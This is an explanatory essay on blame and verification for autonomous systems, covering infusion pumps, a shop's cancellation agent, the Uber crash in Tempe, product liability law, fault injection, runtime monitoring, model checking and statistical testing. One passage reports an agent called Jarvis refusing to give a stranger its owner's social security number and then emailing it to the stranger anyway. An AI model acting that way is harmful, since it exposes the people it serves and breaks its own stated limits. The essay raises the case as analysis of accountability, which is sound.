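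Sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm a system causes. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Society accepts such losses and spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

### When people supply the meaning of the task

The self-checking pump fits this scheme well. Its designers fixed the rules, and the nurse supplies everything the pump doesn't represent, including the drug, the dose and the patient. If the nurse entered the wrong rate, the nurse controlled that number and could have checked it. If the line was blocked and the pump didn't stop because its pressure threshold was too high, the designers controlled the threshold and could have tested it. If the alarm sounded and nobody came, the staff may be at fault, or the managers who set the number of nurses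 on the ward.

More than one person can meet both conditions for the same accident. The pump's designers know that people misplace decimal points and could have added a dose limit, and the hospital could have bought pumps that had one. Blaming the designers and the hospital doesn't excuse the nurse.

### When the system interprets the task

The customer who typed "cancel my duplicate order" didn't say what counts as a duplicate, so the model had to infer it. Several of the nurse's duties in the first case therefore fall to other people in the second.

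| Duty | Self-checking pump | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | The pump's designers | The shop, which decides what the agent may spend and which actions need approval |
| Answering alarms | The nurse on the ward | Whoever the shop appoints, which may be nobody |
| Specifying the goal | The doctor and the nurse, as an exact rate | The customer, in ordinary words, and the shop, in its standing instructions |
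| Validating the interpretation | The nurse, before each infusion | The shop and the model's developer, before release; the customer only if the agent asks |

The last duty changes most. The nurse can check their interpretation of the doctor's order before pressing start, but the agent interprets each request much faster than a person would, often with nobody watching. The shop and the developer therefore have to check how it will handle requests that no one has typed yet.

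They can do this only approximately. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 cancellations a month, and tests suggest that it picks the wrong order in 0.5 per cent of them. The shop can expect about 50 wrong cancellations a month, but it can't tell which customers they will affect. Much of the argument about responsibility is over whether knowing the likely error rate, without being able to predict the individual errors, is enough for blame.

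### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias thinks it isn't enough. In his second version of the Mars example, the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. Then it drives into a hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was reasonable, the code was correct, and the vehicle acted on experience it had collected after landing.

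Matthias gives a similar example of a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses a meeting as a result. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias thinks a statistic about most lifts doesn't settle who is responsible for one of them.

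In his account, programmers lose control by degrees:

- A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one.
- A programmer who gives a system facts and rules to reason with may not know the order in which it will use them, but can still read and correct them.
- Someone who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and has to infer it from tests.
- If the network goes on learning in use, the tests go out of date. It also learns by trial and error, so its designers have to allow it some errors.

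Matthias argues that at the end of this progression, nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for deserving blame.

The progression doesn't match the difference between self-monitoring and task representation. NASA's Remote Agent represented its task in models that engineers could read and correct, so by this account the engineers kept much of their control. A pump with a learned blockage detector would still monitor only itself, yet nobody could predict exactly when it would stop. Any gap in responsibility in these cases arises because people can't inspect or predict what a machine has learned, whether about its task or about itself.

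Since 2004, researchers have become able to read some of what a network represents, as they did with the Othello network, although they can also miss a rule that a model is following. Many learned systems, including most language models, now stop learning when their developers release them. Porter and colleagues identify a further difficulty with systems whose copies do keep learning. Regulators usually approve the first car or aircraft of a type and assume that the thousandth will behave the same way. That assumption fails if each copy learns from its own surroundings, and after an accident it may be hard to tell a design error from an error in what one copy learned.

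### Three gaps with the same causes

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace part of the problem to when designers specify what a system should do. They call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. It contributes to the responsibility gap, because designers have little control over behaviour they couldn't specify. It also contributes to a liability gap, in which the victim bears the loss because no one else has a legal duty to pay.

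They trace all of these gaps to three root causes: the system's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and people hand over decisions to it that they used to make themselves.

One case is AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Doctors can raise a septic patient's blood pressure with fluids or drugs, and they disagree about the best balance. The program takes 48 variables from the patient's electronic record, assigns the patient to one of 750 states, and recommends doses that should lead to a better-scoring state. The doctors intend to cure the patient, which isn't quite the same as reaching a better-scoring state. The record omits some fluid losses and much of what a doctor finds by examining the patient, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient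 who a doctor can see already has too much.

A doctor who accepts the program's advice without question gives up most of their control over the decision, even though they formally make it and remain responsible for it. They could keep that control by working out the answer independently every time, but they would then get little benefit from the program.

The self-checking pump also has a wide semantic gap, since its specification doesn't cover patients. The nurse closes that gap at each infusion by working out what the doctor meant. If a machine does this instead, someone has to notice when it misinterprets the doctor, and a busy doctor may find that harder than deciding on the dose.

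The liability gap is easiest to see if a machine replaces the doctor completely. Under English law, if a doctor negligently harms a patient, the hospital that employs the doctor usually has to pay compensation even if the hospital did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability requires a civil wrong by an employee or someone in a similar position. A program can't commit one because it isn't a legal person, so the patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the program, or else sue the manufacturer.

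Burton and colleagues thought in 2019 that a claim against the manufacturer would often fail. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 requires the patient to prove a defect, though not fault, and it probably doesn't cover software supplied without a physical medium. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, as it might in a machine that keeps learning. A hospital could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with machines, at its patients' expense. Burton and colleagues argue for "tech neutrality", which would remove that incentive.

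### Whether the responsibility gap is real

Many critics think Matthias should have looked for control in the decision to use the system. Whoever decided to install the lift or launch the shop's agent knew that it would sometimes go wrong. People ordinarily accept this sort of blame. A haulage company that makes its drivers work without sleep can't predict which of them will crash, but it deserves blame when one does.

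Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) summarise several such replies in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. Some philosophers think that senior people, such as military commanders, have enough control over the machines they use to be responsible for what those machines do. Others accept that a system can behave in ways nobody foresaw, but trace even this behaviour to the people who chose to take the risk. On this view, those people deserve blame if they showed too little regard for everyone they put at risk. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

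The reply about deployment works well when people know roughly how often a system fails, but it changes what they are to blame for. If the shop released an agent it knew to be careless, it deserves blame for releasing it. Suppose instead that human clerks used to cancel the wrong order in 1 per cent of cases, twice as often as the agent. The shop's decision then looks reasonable, and it may deserve no blame for any of the agent's 50 errors a month, yet the 50 customers affected still have a fair complaint. If clerks had made the errors, each customer could have complained about a particular person's carelessness.

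That remaining gap may be tolerable if the shop refunds everyone, but it is harder to accept when someone dies or when nobody had thought to test for the failure. A company could also benefit from knowing as little as possible about its own product, so it matters that a company can't use its ignorance as an excuse if it could have tested its agent and chose not to.

### Sharing out responsibility in advance

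Another, more practical reply is that people can decide before an accident who has to do what. Porter, Ryan and colleagues begin by separating four meanings of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person may have helped to cause an event, may have a task or duty attached to a role, may be legally liable, or may be morally responsible. None of the first three is enough to make someone morally responsible. The nurse whose mislabelled bottle harmed a patient helped to cause the harm and had a duty to give the right drug, but wasn't to blame.

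They also set four criteria for giving someone a duty. The duty should be clear, suit the situation, be feasible, and not conflict with the person's other duties. For instance, they consider it unfeasible to expect someone to take control of a self-driving vehicle safely in under ten seconds.

Porter and colleagues use the example of an imaginary crewless cargo ship. A remote operator on shore sees that it is on course to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before the operator can act. The ship switches to steering itself. Salt has covered its camera lenses, so the software doesn't detect the other vessel, and several sailors die in the collision. The operator's failure to send a command was one of the causes. But the operator couldn't have sent it, so Porter and colleagues see no good reason for blame unless the operator could have tried something else, such as raising an alarm.

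They then trace the causes further back, to whoever designed or chose the cameras for use at sea, whoever was supposed to maintain them, and whoever provided the connection. If the owners had drawn the same diagram before the voyage, they might have noticed that nobody had a clear duty to clean the lenses.

This can prevent the ordinary failure in which everyone assumes that someone else is checking. It can't make an unpredictable machine predictable, and Porter and colleagues don't claim that it solves the responsibility gap. The shop could appoint an employee to review 200 of the agent's cancellations a month. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, she would find one mistake on average and miss the other 49, so the shop couldn't fairly blame her for those.

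Burton and colleagues suggest that during the design stage, engineers, lawyers and people who know the work should discuss borderline cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle. They would compare their judgements with their general principles and revise both until the two agreed, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The designers would then have more control over what the car does in those cases, and more responsibility for it. The method doesn't cover changes people make to a system after the design stage.

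### Whether a machine could be responsible

Most writers deny that a machine can meet the conditions for blame, even when no person does. Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, describes the move from automation to autonomy as a shift of responsibility to the system, but adds that a technical system can't be held morally responsible. It concludes that engineers have to make the system dependable instead.

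The case for holding machines responsible is better than it first sounds, because most people already blame companies, which aren't conscious either. The philosopher Christian List argues that a company is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can form judgements about them, and controls what it does. He thinks an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions. To do so, it would need to represent the people its actions affect and the limits on what it may do to them, though these representations alone wouldn't be enough.

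Current systems do not meet even this standard. The agent Jarvis refused to give a stranger its owner's social security number, then sent the stranger an email containing it. To satisfy List's conditions, an agent would have to apply such a limit consistently, connect it to the reason behind it, and change its conduct when someone pointed out a mistake. Engineers might eventually build an agent that meets these conditions.

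Other philosophers would require more of a machine before holding it responsible. Porter and colleagues list things that writers have said machines lack, including sentience, consciousness, understanding, and the ability to act for reasons of their own. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we can't hold a machine responsible unless we can punish it, and that we can't punish something that can't suffer. Developers can retrain an agent or switch it off, which may prevent the next accident, but they do the same with any faulty product. The comparison with companies is also disputed, because a machine has no members, and Porter and colleagues treat a company's moral responsibility as ultimately that of its members.

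List's conditions concern what a system can do, so evidence could show whether a machine meets them. It is much less clear what evidence would show that a machine had reasons of its own or could suffer. Deciding too early that a machine can be held responsible also carries a practical risk, because a company that profits from an agent could pass the blame to something that has no money and can't apologise in any way that matters to the victim.

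### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The software was driving at about 44 miles an hour, with a safety driver at the wheel. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

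| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
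| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The wrong labels did so much harm because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal typical of its type. It therefore predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

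The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking. They were worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the driver to take over. The software gave the driver no warning during that second. By the end of it, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking fully. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

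The car's self-monitoring reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, because the hardware was working and the software was following its design. The error was in how the software represented the road and the people on it.

The safety driver was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel, but her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. NTSB investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. By a rough calculation, a driver at that speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the road allowed needs about 51 metres to stop. Even with a slow reaction of 2.5 seconds, she would have needed only about 71 metres.

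### Whether blame followed control

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors had to decide who was criminally responsible for the fatal crash in Arizona. In 2019 they announced that they saw no basis for charging Uber. The county attorney had still not decided whether to charge the driver when Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) appeared that November. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' probation. Uber settled with the victim's family out of court, so the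 driver "alone carried liability for the incident", as Porter and colleagues put it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, even when that person had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers.

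The driver doesn't fit the description perfectly. She could have stopped the car, and she knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. But several people at Uber also had control, and they had more time to use it:

- Uber trained its drivers to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. The company therefore knew about the hazard that its software design left out.
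- Uber's system switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while it was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With that braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and there were technical reasons for not running both systems together, but Uber didn't fully replace what it had switched off.
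- In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.
- Managers could check on drivers with a camera inside the car, but did so infrequently. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

The driver's duty was clear, but it was also hard to perform well. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and it is doubtful that one person could stay alert for a whole shift. So the driver deserved some blame, and her conviction was not necessarily unfair in itself. But it was unfair that no one whose decisions had made her the last safeguard faced a criminal charge. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street five years later had no driver to prosecute.

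### Product liability and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Recent laws in Europe deal with these problems mainly by deciding in advance who pays or who answers for the driving. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the law it replaces, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It also closes several of the openings that Burton and colleagues found in the older rules:

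- Software counts as a product, however the manufacturer supplies it.
- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.
- If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, and the victim shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

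A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is the same for a pump with fixed rules and one with a learned model, but a system's internal workings still matter in narrower ways. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale, and a system that nobody can explain is more likely to qualify for the easier rules of proof. If most new pumps check themselves by comparing the dose with a drug library, a court might also decide that patients are entitled to expect this check, and the lack of any task representation could then count as a defect.

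The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent had cancelled the wrong lamp order. Manufacturers can still generally avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the 1987 Act still applies.

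In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The safety principles used to decide this must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for dangerous driving or other offences that arise from the way it drives. That person must still take over if the car signals them to with enough notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

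If a self-driving car injures someone, the insurer pays first, under an earlier Act of 2018, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. For cars, this largely closes the gap that vicarious liability leaves when a machine replaces an employee.

Under the 2024 Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The definition therefore depends on what people are doing as well as on what the car can do. It does not require the car to represent its task, learn, or monitor its own sensors. The Uber car would not have met the definition, because the safety driver's job was to watch the road and intervene. In a British trial arranged in the same way, the Act would not protect the driver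 from prosecution.

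## How each kind of system can be verified

Before the British government authorises a car as self-driving, the company behind it will have to show that the car drives safely. Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people wanted. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes validation as confirming that the finished system behaves as intended in its real surroundings, which includes whether customers find it acceptable.

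A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Ariane 5's inertial units shut down exactly as their specification required. The infusion pump with self-checks (version B) meets its specification even when it delivers 50 mL an hour to a patient who needs 5. In both cases the fault lies in what Burton and colleagues call the semantic gap, and testing against the specification would not reveal it.

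### Breaking a system on purpose

To find out whether self-checks work, engineers deliberately damage the system and record whether the checks detect it. This is called fault injection. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), a survey, describes a physical method, which bombards a chip with particles from an accelerator, and a logical one, which changes the contents of its memory. *ZOFI* (2019) describes a tool for the logical method. A typical experiment goes like this:

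1. Run the program normally and record how long it takes.
2. Run it again, pause it at a random moment and flip one bit, so that a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.
3. Let the program run to the end.
4. Record whether the fault had no effect, caused a failure or set off one of the system's own checks.
5. Repeat this many times.

The usual summary of the results is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the self-checks detect:

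diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failure rate / total dangerous failure rate

Suppose version B of the pump can fail dangerously in three ways, at these invented rates:

| Dangerous failure | Failures per million hours | Do the self-checks detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The motor runs too fast | 6 | Yes, its speed leaves the permitted range |
| The battery dies during an infusion | 3 | Yes, the charge falls below its limit |
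| The pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading | 1 | No, the reading stays in range |

The coverage is 9/10, or 90 per cent. If a group of hospitals runs its pumps for 5 million hours a year, it can expect about 50 dangerous failures, and the checks will miss 5 of them. At 99 per cent coverage, the checks would miss about one every two years.

Engineers estimate coverage by injecting a sample of faults, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample's size and mix. If the checks detect 900 of 1,000 injected faults, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 100 faults and the same detection rate, it is about 6. If the engineers inject equal numbers of the three failures in the table, the checks detect only two thirds of them, although they would detect nine tenths of the failures that happen in hospitals. To estimate coverage accurately, engineers have to know how often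 each failure occurs in use.

Those rates can change as a machine ages. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) therefore treats coverage as varying over time. If old pressure sensors stick six times as often as new ones and nothing else changes, including the checks, the pump's coverage falls to 9/15, or 60 per cent.

A technician can find some of the failures that the self-checks miss. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separates failures that a periodic proof test would detect from those that appear only when someone needs the function. Clamping the pump's tube once a year is a proof test for the pressure sensor. If the sensor stuck at a random time, the fault would go undetected for six months on average.

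Missed failures also limit the value of backups. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) considers a space circuit with two adders. If one fails and the system detects it, the other takes over. If the system misses the failure, the circuit enters an unsafe state in which it goes on using wrong results. When the system detects 99 per cent of failures, one first failure in a hundred leads straight to this state, however reliable the second adder is.

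Even a pump with 100 per cent diagnostic coverage would deliver the nurse's tenfold overdose, because nothing in it has failed.

### Checking a rule while the pump runs

Detecting a fault is no use unless the pump then does the right thing in time. A designer might write this rule: whenever the pump detects a motor fault, it stops within 100 milliseconds. In the notation of the relief helicopters' monitor, the rule is

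□(fault detected → ♦[0, 100] pump stopped)

The square means "always", the diamond means "at some point in the interval", and the arrow means "implies". A runtime monitor can check the rule on a trace, which is a series of timed observations.

| Time in milliseconds | Observation | State of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor running, no fault | Nothing due |
| 200 | Fault detected | Pump must stop by 300 |
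| 260 | Pump stopped | Deadline met |
| 9,000 | Pump running again | Nothing due |
| 9,400 | Fault detected | Pump must stop by 9,500 |
| 9,480 | Pump still running | Undecided, 20 milliseconds left |
| 9,501 | Pump still running | Violated |

At 260 milliseconds the monitor can't yet report that the pump obeys the rule, because the pump could still fail to stop in time after a later fault. Until the run ends, the verdict is either "violated" or "inconclusive". The monitor can establish a violation only because the rule sets a deadline. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) points out that if a rule of this form had no time limit and required only that the pump stop eventually, no finite trace could show whether the pump obeyed it. A pump that has run for an hour after a fault might still stop in the next minute.

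A monitor that reports the violation at 9,501 milliseconds can help investigators, but it is too late to protect the patient. Sifakis and Harel (2022) stress in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that a monitor must detect a problem early enough for a trusted backup to handle it. If a separate relay needs 30 milliseconds to cut the motor's power, the monitor has to trigger it by 9,470 milliseconds, before the pump has broken any rule.

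The monitor also covers only the run it observes. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) contrasts this with classical verification, which covers every run a system could have. For a program as simple as the pump's, engineers can often use both monitoring and verification. Suppose the software checks for a fault signal every 20 milliseconds and takes at most 10 milliseconds to respond, and the motor takes at most 50 milliseconds to stop. The total is at most 80 milliseconds, so if those three figures are right, the pump obeys the rule in every run. But the rule applies only to faults the pump has detected, not to those it misses because a sensor sticks, so engineers still have to measure coverage after proving the rule.

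### Proving what an agent will choose

A system that represents its task chooses between actions, so its designers want to know that it will choose well in situations they haven't tried. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for systems whose decisions come from a symbolic agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The method uses model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a property holds in all of them.

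A full model of the world would have infinitely many runs, so Dennis and colleagues leave the world out. They separate the agent from the software that controls the motors and processes the sensor data. A layer in between turns measurements such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "a thruster is broken". A model checker feeds the agent every combination of statements it could receive and checks what the agent chooses in each case. They aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

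One of their examples is a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. It may leave the area only when it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty:

□(**B** can leave → **B** found ∨ **B** area empty)

Here **B** means "the robot believes" and ∨ means "or". Dennis and colleagues checked this formula automatically. To see how the check works, we can reduce the building to two squares, which the robot visits in order.

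| Sensor in square 1 | Sensor in square 2 | Robot's belief | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Not visited | It has found someone | Leaves |
| Nobody | A person | It has found someone | Leaves |
| Nobody | Nobody | The area is empty | Leaves |

The property holds in all three possible runs, so the proof is complete. It covers every sequence of sensor reports, whereas a test covers only the sequences someone thought to try.

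Suppose a survivor lies in square 2 under a sheet of metal that blocks the sensor. The robot's run is then the one in the last row. It believes the area is empty and leaves, which satisfies the property even though the survivor is still there. The proof shows how the robot acts on its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true.

Dennis and colleagues make this limit explicit. They could prove that the robot really finds the person on a three-by-three grid by adding three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when one is in its square, it believes it has reached a square exactly when it has, and the person stays still. The last assumption is needed because, in the two-square building, the robot will never meet a survivor who crawls from square 2 to square 1 while it moves the other way.

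They found a similar limit with a second robot, which lifts rubble. They couldn't prove that the robot would free the survivor, because the rubble might never clear, but they proved that once it believes a person is at some location, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free.

The Uber crash in Tempe shows both the use and the limits of such a proof. A model checker would have reported a violation of the property "whenever the car believes a collision is imminent, it brakes at once", because Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second wait before braking. But for more than four seconds before that wait, the software had no belief that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road, so its choices could have satisfied the property while the car drove towards her.

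Model checking also works only on decisions that someone has written down as rules. A language-model agent has no list of plans for a model checker to explore, but engineers can still verify the software around the model, for example by proving that the software never sends a refund above £100 without approval.

### Rules that only a task model can state

It might seem that the more a machine represents, the harder it must be to verify. Often it is, but some important properties are easier to check when the machine has an explicit model of its task. One is the pump's dose limit of 10 mg an hour. Version B has no data to check it against, but for version C, which stores the drug's concentration, the rule is

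□(rate × concentration ≤ 10)

If the limit is hard, engineers can confirm with a few lines of reasoning that the software rejects every setting above it. As with the search robot, this assumes that a stored value is correct, and in the fentanyl overdoses it was wrong.

A larger example is air traffic control, where controllers give pilots instructions by radio and pilots must repeat the safety-related parts back. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) wrote several of these duties as formulas in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*. One formula states that a pilot told to descend must repeat the instruction within 30 seconds. Their monitor combines the radio conversation with data on each aircraft's position and movement, so it can also check whether the aircraft then descends.

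They tested the logic by altering recorded events, much as engineers inject faults into hardware. For instance, they removed a pilot's reply or moved it half a second past the deadline. The monitor gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 artificial cases.

Before the monitor can check real traffic, though, a speech recogniser has to transcribe the radio and a language model has to turn each sentence into a formal statement. In three hours of traffic at an airport near Pittsburgh, people who hadn't seen the monitor's results found 12 violations. The figures for the best language model work out to 11 of those 12 found, with 3 false alarms. When the researchers let the same model reason before answering, it found only 7. With only 12 violations to test on, the better result is compatible with a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 62 per cent to nearly 100.

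Luvini and colleagues also replayed the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, which killed 71 people. An airliner's collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb while the crew were descending on a controller's instruction. Official rules give that system priority over the controller. In the replay, the monitor reported the violation five seconds after the command to climb, about half a minute before the aircraft collided. A check on the health of the aircraft's equipment would not have detected the problem, since the conflict was between two instructions. The replay favours the monitor, however, because the researchers rebuilt the data from the official investigation and knew what had gone wrong.

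The researchers chose the 30-second limit themselves. The international rules require the pilot to repeat the instruction but set no deadline. A monitor can time the reply to the second, but someone still has to set the limit.

### Counting failures in learned systems

The speech recogniser and the language model learned from examples, and engineers have no formula that defines a correct answer. They can prove narrow properties of some neural networks, for example that changing the pixels of one particular image by less than a set amount won't change its label. They can't prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody has defined mathematically what a pedestrian looks like, so they run trials and count the failures.

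Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. A system with a true rate of one in 10,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, engineers need about 47,000 trials in total.

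The shop's agent would take three months to handle 30,000 cancellations. Someone would also have to establish what each customer meant, which may require asking them. If the shop then switches to a newer language model, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the trials tested a different system.

Trials alone cannot practically show that a system has a very low failure rate. According to Fisher and colleagues, aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of trials, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years.

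Road testing has the same problem. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 45 papers and consulted 13 people, most of them from industry. They report that millions of kilometres of driving could in theory show that a car is safe enough, but that this costs too much and can still miss rare errors.

### Why the trials must resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose a car's software misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 100 at night (again, invented figures), and a tenth of the pedestrians it will meet are out at night. Its overall failure rate is about one in 1,000. If engineers run all 30,000 trials in daylight, the software has a 74 per cent chance of having no failures. They would report a failure rate below one in 10,000, when the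 true rate is about ten times that.

Companies can produce this kind of error on purpose. California has used the disengagement rate, which measures how often a human driver takes over from a test car's automated driving. In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) object that a company can lower the rate by choosing easy routes, times of day and weather.

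Simulation makes trials easier to run, but verification remains difficult. Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to validate a whole autonomous system. They reject the idea that a low risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because someone has to explain how simulated miles relate to real ones, and because some simulated miles test much more than others. For example, a million simulated miles on an empty motorway reveal little about how a system would handle a busy junction.

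Engineers can instead steer the simulation towards dangerous situations. This finds faults faster, but the measured failure rate applies only to those situations, so engineers need to know how common they are to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Engineers can also save effort by grouping scenarios that should give the same result and testing one from each group. For example, a car should stop for a pedestrian whether their coat is red or blue. But a neural network may respond to the colour, so the grouping also needs some testing.

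### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No set of trials covers everything, so engineers also try to detect inputs unlike the training data while a system runs. A simple method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested in 2016, uses a neural network's confidence. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. If the highest is 0.98, the software accepts that label, but if the highest is only 0.4, it treats the image as unfamiliar, and a car using the software might slow down.

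How well this works depends on how unfamiliar the input is. OpenOOD v1.5, a large comparison of detectors published in 2023 by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, measured how often a detector gives a higher "unfamiliar" score to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On a standard network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, the best add-on method scored about 96 per cent for images very unlike the training data. For new kinds of object that resembled the old ones, it scored about 78 per cent, while the simple confidence method scored 76 per cent. The similar cases may matter more on the road, where a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist.

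Language models need a different test, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues asked models the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method rated the wrong one as less certain about 79 per cent of the time. In the duplicate lamp example, if the model picks order 1042 in six attempts and 1057 in four, the disagreement is a good reason for the software to ask the customer. If the model picks 1057, her brother's lamp, all ten times, the software finds no disagreement and cancels the wrong order.

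Any monitor of this kind can miss a confident mistake, because its evidence comes from the network that made the mistake. Sifakis and Harel mention a report of a car's autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A glowing yellow disc is a familiar input to such a network, so the monitor may not detect either low confidence or an unfamiliar input.

To catch the mistake, the monitor needs evidence from another source. A map might show no traffic lights on that stretch of road, or the car might calculate that the light isn't getting closer as it drives. Fisher and colleagues describe a simpler version of the problem, in which a sensor has lost its calibration and sends wrong readings at the right rate. To detect this, the monitor needs a description of what the readings should look like. Outside evidence can also be wrong, as the error in the Cruise car's map showed, but it is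 less likely to be wrong in the same way at the same moment.

### Proof, estimates and judgement

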